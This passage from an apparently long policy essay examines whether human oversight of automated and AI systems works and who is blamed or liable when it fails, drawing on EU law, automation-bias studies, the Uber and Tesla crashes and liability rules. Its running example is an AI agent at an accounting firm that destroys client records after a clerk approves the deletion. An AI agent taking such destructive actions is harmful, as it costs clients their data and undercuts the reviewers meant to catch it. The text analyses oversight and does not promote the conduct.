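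The main argument against abolishing it is that prosecutors could face long delays, because almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence. In an earlier debate, Baroness Kidron drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, asking how the law could exempt evidence that was so common (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). Chakrabarti's amendment would have avoided most of the delay, because a text message that nobody disputes would have been admitted directly. Lord Arbuthnot told the House that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements and that their criminal courts have not ground to a halt.

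Simply bringing back section 69 might achieve little. In a shoplifting case in the early 1990s, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills were working. If a witness with no technical knowledge can vouch for a complicated system, the court may be reassured while learning almost nothing about the software. Fujitsu staff did vouch for Horizon in some of the prosecutions. Access to error logs and the right to have an independent expert examine them would help a defendant more.

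The committee that writes the procedure rules had computer evidence on its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026), as part of an item on hearsay. But the Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026, which it made in June, left the part on hearsay unchanged and the presumption in place. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, had complained in March that the government seemed to regard the whole question as "too hard to deal with", according to Parallel Parliament. He also reported that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, the system some branches used before Horizon.

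### What EU law asks of a human check

European law often makes the opposite assumption, that a machine may be wrong and a person should be there to catch its mistakes.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or deciding who gets public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The safeguards should be in proportion to the risk. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

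Another provision, Article 26(2), requires operators to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither provision sets a minimum for how many of the system's errors these people must catch. A developer can supply a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and an operator can train its staff, without anyone finding out whether the staff notice mistakes.

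The duty on automation bias is particularly hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* explains that proving a reviewer relied too much on the machine often requires knowing what the right decision was. In many cases, such as choosing between two job applicants, nobody can be certain which decision was right.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the automated refusal of a loan. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

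Because of the word "solely", organisations can try to avoid the rule by having somebody sign off on each decision. To prevent this, guidelines from European data protection authorities require meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender has the final say.

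Under that ruling, Article 22 can still apply when a human makes the final decision. But someone has to show how heavily that person relied on the machine, and a rejected borrower has no easy way to find out.

### Green's case against required oversight

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

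Green first argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. They tend to defer to the machine, and when they override it, they often make the decision less accurate or less fair. Meaningful review is a better aim than a token sign-off, but nobody has shown how to achieve it reliably.

His second argument is that when governments rely on such checks anyway, the checks make a doubtful algorithm easier to defend without making it better. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame that official for failing to catch the error, even though they chose the algorithm and the official only reviewed its output.

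Doctors' review of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, seems to have given false assurance. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the system recommended unsafe or incorrect treatments in several cases. Its providers had assumed that doctors would catch such errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge its recommendations.

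Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Green wants to stop governments from treating human involvement as proof of safety, but he doesn't want to remove people from decisions.

### Whether the checks work

An experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova supports both parts of Green's argument. For *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), they gave 292 online participants a prediction task and let them choose between equally accurate advice from an algorithm or another person. Some had to accept the advice they chose, while others could adjust it.

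In one experiment, participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and being able to adjust its advice made them 7 percentage points more likely to choose it. But their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, where corrections would have helped most.

The experiment tested ordinary people on an unfamiliar task with little at stake, so professionals might do better, though some evidence suggests that they struggle too. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Their accuracy fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists went from about 82% correct to about 46%.

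The EDPS also describes a study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals by the European Commission's research service. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This is a problem for any law that relies on a reviewer to protect applicants from discrimination.

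Other evidence counts against Green's more general claim. In a radiology study of about 32,000 scans, doctors overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases, and those overrides were right nearly nine times in ten. That is about 640 overrides, of which perhaps 570 corrected an error and 70 introduced one, so the doctors left about 500 fewer errors than the tool would have made alone.

Those figures cover only the cases in which the doctors disagreed with the tool, so they don't show how many of its errors the doctors accepted. The doctors corrected more than half of the tool's mistakes if it was wrong on 1,000 scans, but only about a fifth if it was wrong on 3,000. The check was worth having in either case, but in the second it would be a poor reason to trust the tool.

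Child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also did better than Green's account would suggest. They used a computer's risk score to help decide which reports of suspected abuse to investigate, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

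The workers had their own information about each family, so they could check the score against it. The doctors in the larger radiology study could likewise look at the scans. But access to the evidence can't be the whole explanation, since the 27 radiologists could see the mammograms and were still misled. The mammogram study included far more wrong suggestions than a good tool would produce, and it measured how much a wrong suggestion harmed their judgement, not whether doctors and a tool together beat the tool alone. Both results can be true, because experts can catch enough wrong advice to be useful even if some of it misleads them badly.

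A low override rate can also have very different causes. From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers could change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The Polish digital rights group Panoptykon found that advisers changed fewer than 1% of the results. The radiologists' override rate was also low, at 2%, but they were free to disagree and were usually right when they did.

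Green is therefore right that a rule requiring a human check is not evidence that the check works. His argument is weaker if he means that such checks can rarely work. The results depend on who does the checking, what they can see and what happens to them if they disagree, and writing "human oversight" into a law does not settle any of these.

### The EDPS's conditions

The EDPS agrees with much of Green's diagnosis. It argues that oversight cannot make up for a defective system, and warns that organisations may test their systems less thoroughly if they expect a person to catch the errors. It also argues that a decision can still be automated when a human supervises it. If reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS thinks the operator should treat the system as though it were deciding by itself.

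Unlike Green, the EDPS concentrates on how to make the check work. It adopts four conditions from research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues:

- The system gives the reviewer a way to intervene and override it.
- The reviewer has the information needed to understand and evaluate its decisions.
- The reviewer is really free to override it when that is appropriate.
- The reviewer intends to do the job properly, for example by trying to keep decisions fair.

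All four conditions are necessary. The clerk who saw only a folder's name and size would fail the second even with a "refuse" button, good intentions and a manager who welcomed refusals. If the display were complete but the manager punished delays, the clerk would fail the third.

The EDPS wants organisations to help reviewers meet these conditions by giving them enough time, stable and healthy working conditions, and no reason to fear the consequences of an override. It also wants systems to show the confidence level of their output and explain how they reached it. However, it cites an experiment with 220 clinicians in which simple explanations attached to wrong recommendations made the clinicians' treatment choices worse. An explanation can help a reviewer find an error or make the error more convincing, so an operator has to test which it does.

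Meeting the conditions also costs money. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to judge a case properly and would have needed twelve to decide it alone, the machine saves only two minutes. An organisation that bought it to cut staff will be tempted to allow one minute for review. Green's proposal has the advantage that an agency must show in advance that its check works. The agency would therefore have to count the cost of effective review before deciding whether to automate.

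The two approaches complement each other, because the EDPS's conditions describe what a reviewer needs and the evidence Green demands would show whether those conditions are enough. An operator could get that evidence by planting errors, as Anthropic did with its testers. The EDPS's document is guidance and doesn't interpret the law, so it doesn't require anyone to do this. But it defines effective oversight as having a real, positive effect on outcomes, and establishing that effect takes some kind of measurement.

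The conditions would have helped the victims of Robodebt less, because even a well-supported reviewer could have cancelled only one false debt at a time. When a rule is wrong, reviewers also need a way to get it suspended. At the accounting firm, three successful complaints about the same rule in a month could stop the agent from applying it until a partner had checked whether the rule was wrong.

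## Who gets blamed when people and machines fail together

When an accounting firm's AI agent destroys a client's records, outsiders soon learn that a clerk approved the deletion. They may never learn who designed the screen, set the length of the queue or wrote the rule the agent applied. The clerk is therefore likely to get more blame than their control over the outcome justifies.

### The moral crumple zone

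In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a person who works with an automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails, much as the front of a car is designed to crumple and absorb the force of a crash. The crumple zone in a car protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology, because people conclude that the operator was at fault and the machine was sound.

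Elish argues that blame falls on the person nearest the failure, who had limited control, while designers, managers and regulators with as much control or more get less attention. This can happen even if that person made serious mistakes, and without anyone planning it. Elish is writing about how the public assigns blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside, though she thinks public opinion can influence official reports and the law.

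One of her main cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the water supply, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, letting the core's cooling water drain away. The control room operators, surrounded by alarms, thought there was too much water and turned off the backup pumps. Over a third of the core melted.

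Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. But no instrument in the control room had shown the level of cooling water directly. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also known about problems with the pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. A presidential commission criticised the design of the control room but still concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

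Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Pilots learn to recover from a stall by lowering the nose, and Elish accepts that this crew should have had enough knowledge and time to do it.

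The aircraft also made the pilots' job harder. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. CNN's report on the official investigation opened with the pilots' confusion and left the known fault in the sensors to the second half.

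Aviation rules encourage blaming the pilot. US regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, that failure is the only fault under the rules.

Three Mile Island is the more convincing of Elish's two cases, because the operators there acted reasonably on false information, whereas the pilots in the other case got a basic manoeuvre wrong. She also chose both cases to illustrate her idea, so they can't show how common moral crumple zones are. She gives a counterexample herself, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Technicians had typed commands incorrectly, but newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and by the time the accidents became public, almost two years after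 the first, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly right after well-publicised accidents.

### Experiments on blame

Faas and colleagues' drone experiment measured how responsible people felt for their own part in a crash, while other researchers have tested how outsiders assign blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (*Nature Human Behaviour*), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked 786 people about a car that had killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on a scale up to 100.

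When the main driver was driving correctly and the backup wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, participants put most of the blame on the backup, whether it was a person or a machine. When the main driver made a mistake and the backup failed to correct it, participants' blame ratings were about 17 points higher for people than for machines, after adjusting for whether each was the main driver or the backup.

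The machine also received less blame when there was a person in the car. A machine that was the main driver scored 57 for blame if its backup was a person, and 68 if its backup was also a machine. This comparison is imperfect, because the machine had made both mistakes in the all-machine car. In a second study, with 382 people, a fully automated car scored 76, while a machine whose human backup had also failed to act scored 60.

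In all five studies by Awad and colleagues, participants blamed people more than machines when both had made mistakes. The size of the gap is much less certain, since it was about 11 points in the fourth study and under 3 points in the fifth, the largest, with 2,000 people. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient towards faulty automated cars, and suggest that federal safety rules may work better than leaving the standard to lawsuits.

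In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery studied handovers, in which a machine passes control to a person. Thirty Americans eligible for jury service read descriptions of 16 crashes that happened after a semi-autonomous car told its driver to take over. They rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"), and the average was 12.5. The crashes differed in how out of practice the driver was, how difficult the conditions were and how soon the crash followed the handover, but the average for each crash was below 28. The average was about 12 when Avery replaced the AI on the scale with its developers, and about 15 when the replacement was the company that created it.

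The effect was much smaller in a second scenario, about bail. A court's AI recommended bail of $40,000 for a Black defendant where $5,000 would have been more usual, and the judge agreed. Auditors later suspected racial bias. On a scale from 0 (the judge was at fault) to 100 (the AI was at fault), the 65 people who read this version gave an average of 38. Another 65 read that a human expert had made the recommendation, and their average of 47 was not significantly different from an even split.

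Avery thinks people look for someone to blame who can act morally, and so pass over the machine. Participants did rate the AI's moral capacity far below the judge's, at 18 compared with 63. But they may also have thought that a judge should be more careful with advice from a machine than from a human expert.

These results don't prove that the participants were wrong. The judge had time to review the case and made the final decision, and some of Avery's drivers had been at the wheel for half an hour or more before they crashed. Avery's scale also forced participants to take fault away from one party to give it to the other, although both can be fully to blame. The stronger evidence of unfairness is that participants still assigned most of the fault to the driver when the crash came almost immediately after the handover.

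Explaining the difficulty of taking over seems to help. In a further study, 80 people read the bail scenario with the AI, and half also read about research showing that handovers disadvantage the person taking over. The average was 38 for those who read only the scenario and 49 for those who also read about the research. The second group was told clearly that handovers set people up to fail, so they may simply have given the answer this suggested. A lawyer for a blamed operator could call an expert to tell a jury much the same thing.

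### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Insurance Journal (2019) described it as the first US death involving a self-driving vehicle. The car was driving itself, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

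| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and begins a one-second delay before any braking | Still looking down |
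| About 1 | Still in the delay | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the steering wheel |

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although it trained its safety drivers for that situation.

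Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the danger and the driver time to take over, but no alarm sounded when the delay began. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to lessen the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

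The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The car's emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but independent tests by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the car would stop in time or slow down significantly.

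Vasquez had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time that the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone records showed that it was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't. Her lawyers later argued that she was only listening to the show and was looking at work messages on another phone. In either case she was not watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce the force of the impact.

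Uber had made it more likely that a distracted driver would go unnoticed. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Managers still knew about the danger before the crash, because in the 11 months to February 2018 Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anybody had checked Vasquez's recordings, and she had received an award for her performance a few months earlier. The division's head of operations also served as its safety manager, without experience in safety management.

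Arizona required no application from companies testing these cars and no plan for keeping drivers attentive. An order issued earlier that month required companies to give the state a written statement that they met certain conditions, but only if they tested cars with no one inside. Uber was exempt because it used a safety driver, although research consistently finds that people are very bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails.

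The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. The agency does not assign blame, but readers could easily take "probable cause" to mean the person most at fault. If Volvo's simulation is right, Vasquez and whoever switched off Volvo's braking system both have a degree of responsibility of 1 by Chockler and Halpern's measure, so neither ranks above the other.

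### Who was prosecuted

Elish recounts that soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would "likely not be at fault" and that charges against the driver were possible. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, and in March 2019 a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the driver, Vasquez, for negligent homicide. Nobody else at Uber faced charges. Vasquez pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

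Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she could not blame misleading instruments. She knew the rule about phones, and she could have seen Herzberg by looking up. The NTSB calls her long distraction a typical effect of automation, since people's attention drifts when a machine seems to need no help. That explains drifting attention better than it explains her decision to start a television show. But Elish's description fits the outcome, in which the person nearest the crash got a criminal record and the people who had removed the second driver and disabled the Volvo's automatic braking did not.

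### The verdict against Tesla

A jury in Florida divided the blame very differently. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

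In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company, so Tesla owed about $243 million in total. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

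Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. Elish had noticed this mixed message years earlier. In 2015 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said its steering software was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", but insisted that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and remained responsible.

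The jury's 33% is about twice the average share that Avery's participants gave to the company behind the AI. One verdict on different facts doesn't refute Avery's findings, but the jurors had heard weeks of evidence about Tesla's decisions, whereas Avery's participants had read a short description of a crash. People may blame the nearest person partly because they know so little about anyone else. Tesla was also a defendant in the Florida case, and the jurors could divide the fault by percentage, while the court in Vasquez's case considered only her guilt.

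### When "the system" becomes an excuse

Blaming "the system" can be as unfair as blaming the operator, because it can mean that no one is held responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work Elish discusses, used the Therac-25 as an example of the problem of many hands, because so many programmers and executives had worked on it. Newspapers that blamed a "computer mistake" were fair to the technicians, but they also spared whoever had decided the software was safe to sell.

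The NTSB's main criticism of Uber, that it had an "inadequate safety culture", carries the same risk. Nobody can question a culture or hold it to account, but particular people decided to remove the second driver, switch off the Volvo's automatic braking and leave the recordings unwatched. They may have had good reasons, and an investigator should ask each of them what they knew and which alternatives they considered. Senior managers benefit most when nobody asks these questions, since their decisions are the furthest from the crash.

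Careless individuals, too, can escape blame by pointing to the system. If every lapse counts as a natural effect of automation, a driver who puts on a television show has the same excuse as one whose attention drifts after two hours of empty road. That is unfair to drivers who resist the temptation, and to the people who depend on them. Similarly, the hospital's failings don't fully explain why the nurse didn't read the label on a vial.

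Calling somebody a scapegoat means both that they don't deserve the blame and that blaming them protects others. Either claim can be true without the other. Vasquez deserved blame for not watching the road, and the case against her also drew attention away from Uber. Clearing her would have been a mistake, but so was treating her conviction as a full explanation of Herzberg's death.

To decide whether a person deserves blame, an investigator should first establish what that person could see and do in the time available, then find out how other competent people perform in the same position. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the planted command, so a clerk who approves a similar one has made a mistake that most people would make, which suggests the job is badly designed. Uber could have learned from its recordings whether Vasquez was unusually careless or many of its drivers behaved the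 same way. If many did, she would still be at fault, but the managers who could have found out would share much more of the blame.

To decide whether the blame protects others, an investigator should look at what happens to the people who had more control and whether the organisation changes the job. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second person back in each car, installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, kept the Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second delay. These changes don't prove Uber had been negligent, but they show how much of the danger had been within its control. If an accounting firm dismisses the clerk who approved a disastrous deletion and gives a replacement the same screen and 200 daily requests, it has probably made the clerk a scapegoat, even if the clerk was careless.

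## How the law divides liability between developers, operators and individuals

Dismissing a careless clerk does not compensate the client who lost money or records. A court can order the clerk, the accounting firm and the developer, alone or together, to pay compensation. Who pays depends on the kind of claim and, very often, on who kept records.

### Negligence, defective products and employees' mistakes

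People are negligent if they owe somebody a duty of care, take less care than a reasonable person would, and so cause a foreseeable kind of harm. California law makes everyone responsible for injuries that result from their lack of "ordinary care or skill", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A careful person takes a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L, or B < P × L. A manager who sets a threshold makes much the same comparison, but under Hand's formula strangers' losses count as much as the firm's own.

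Product liability law lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product. Under strict liability, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, while EU law now states that it is.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them well. It applies only if an employee did something wrong. An AI agent doesn't count as an employee for this purpose, because the law doesn't treat software as a person who can commit a wrong. An operator's liability for its agent therefore comes mainly from its own negligence and its contracts.

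### One approved payment

Suppose the accounting firm pays suppliers for a client who owns a restaurant. A criminal posing as the restaurant's meat supplier emails the firm with new bank details. The agent updates the supplier's record and asks the clerk to approve a $40,000 payment. The screen shows the correct supplier name and amount. The clerk approves the payment, and the money goes to the criminal.

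The client's simplest claim is for breach of contract, if the firm promised to pay only genuine suppliers. A negligence claim against the firm also looks strong. Phoning the supplier would have cost about $10 in staff time. If one in 1,000 changes of bank details is fraudulent and a typical payment is $40,000, each call prevents an expected loss of $40, so by Hand's formula the firm should have required the call.

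The clerk was probably not negligent, since nothing on the screen looked wrong. If the screen had shown that the bank details changed yesterday, approving without a call would have been careless, and the firm would be vicariously liable. The firm might reply that most people approve such requests, and that most of Anthropic's testers approved requests with far more obvious dangers. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. In 1932 Hand's court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to pick up the forecast, even though few tug companies supplied them.

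Even a careless clerk is unlikely to pay, because the firm has insurance and the clerk doesn't have $40,000. In England, an employer can in principle recover its loss from a careless employee. California's Labor Code, by contrast, generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs. This protection is only financial, and an employer could not have taken on Vaught's conviction or Vasquez's probation.

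The client would have trouble suing the developer. They have no contract, and courts in England and the United States are reluctant to allow negligence claims between strangers over purely financial losses. Product liability usually excludes such losses too. The firm can sue the developer under their own contract, but software contracts often cap what the seller has to pay. The loss will probably stay with the firm, even though the developer could have protected all its customers by adding one line to the screen.

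### AB 316 and the autonomous machine

Defendants have sometimes tried to blame the software itself. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim from a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline liable for negligently giving wrong information.

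California has barred a similar argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316 added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which has been in force since January 2026. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it covers both the accounting firm and the developer. Neither may argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Labour unions supported the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry group TechNet opposed it.

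Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted", and the defences that remain are substantial. In the payment case, the firm could still argue that:

- a careful human bookkeeper would have paid the same invoice, so using an agent made no difference (causation);
- nobody could reasonably have expected this kind of loss (foreseeability);
- the client, the bank or the developer was partly to blame (comparative fault).

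Under AB 316, the client must also still prove every element of a negligence claim. The law removes a defense, but it does not impose liability on anyone who was careful.

The ban and the foreseeability defence may be hard to separate, because a developer that can't argue "the agent decided this by itself" may argue instead that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events, which should limit the overlap. Criminals have sent firms false bank details for years, so the argument would fail here however strange the agent's reasoning was. It is more likely to succeed when an agent causes a new kind of harm, which is close to the case that worried Matthias.

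### The EU's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that go on the market or into use after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier products. The new directive treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

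The directive would not help the restaurant owner. It compensates only individuals, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and loss of data, so it doesn't cover money sent to a criminal. It also excludes property that people use exclusively for professional purposes and any data that they use for professional purposes.

Suppose instead that a family takes its computer to a repair shop, where a technician approves an AI agent's proposal to delete "duplicates" that turn out to be the family's only photographs. If the agent was defective, its developer owes the family compensation, and the technician's carelessness doesn't reduce the amount. The developer may be able to recover part of it from the shop under national law. If one of the parents had carelessly approved the deletion, a court could reduce or refuse the compensation. The developer can't avoid liability to the family through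 its terms of service.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, how people can be expected to use it, and whether it keeps learning after release. If the product is meant to prevent damage, they must also consider whether it failed to do so. This could matter to a company that sells an automated check on other companies' agents.

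Proving a defect in an AI agent is difficult for someone who has never seen its code. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* regards the right to disclosure as the directive's most significant innovation, because manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people they injure. It works in stages:

1. The family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible.
2. The developer must then hand over relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and can require the developer to present the material in an understandable form.
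3. If the developer fails to do so, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
4. If the developer complies but the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the family shows they are likely.

The court also presumes a defect if the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of that kind of defect. The developer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

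The sub-postmasters faced almost the reverse of this, because courts presumed that Horizon was working.

A developer can still escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. For software, this time includes the whole period in which the developer controls the product, for example by supplying updates. A developer that learns of a flaw a year after the sale can't rely on what it knew at the time of sale, and it is liable if its failure to supply a necessary safety update causes damage.

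These rules normally don't apply to the accounting firm, because it is not the agent's manufacturer. They do apply if the firm substantially modifies the agent outside the developer's control and then puts it into service. An operator that retrains an agent or removes its safeguards may therefore take on a manufacturer's liability without realising it.

### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act sets out what developers and operators have to do before any harm occurs, but doesn't itself entitle victims to compensation. The developer of a high-risk system has to manage risks, test the system, write technical documentation and instructions, and make human oversight possible. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the operator has to follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs and manage the input data. The operator also has to report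 risks and incidents, and tell workers and other affected people about the system.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | Main high-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
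| Systems in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly. Developers and operators of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone high-risk uses. An agent that pays suppliers' bills is probably not high-risk, so these rules would not have protected the restaurant owner even after 2027.

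An operator can become a developer under the Act, for instance by turning a general-purpose agent into a tool for ranking job applicants. The 2026 amendments then require the original developer to share its documentation with the operator, disclose the agent's known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. But the original developer owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms is enough, and many developers have good reason to include one.

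The delay also affects compensation. Courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule, but the AI Act imposes no such rules on most developers of high-risk systems until December 2027. Until then, claimants will have to rely on other safety laws or on the directive's other presumptions.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for negligence claims, the AI Liability Directive. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure of information about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to presume that a defendant's carelessness caused the AI's harmful output. This would have helped people sue operators as well as developers. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, with no agreement expected, so national laws still govern most claims against operators.

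In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring both developers and operators to use reasonable care against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 and replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law covers misdirected payments.

### Who has the records

A claimant who can't prove the facts usually loses, whatever the law provides. In the payment case, the result would depend heavily on the records.

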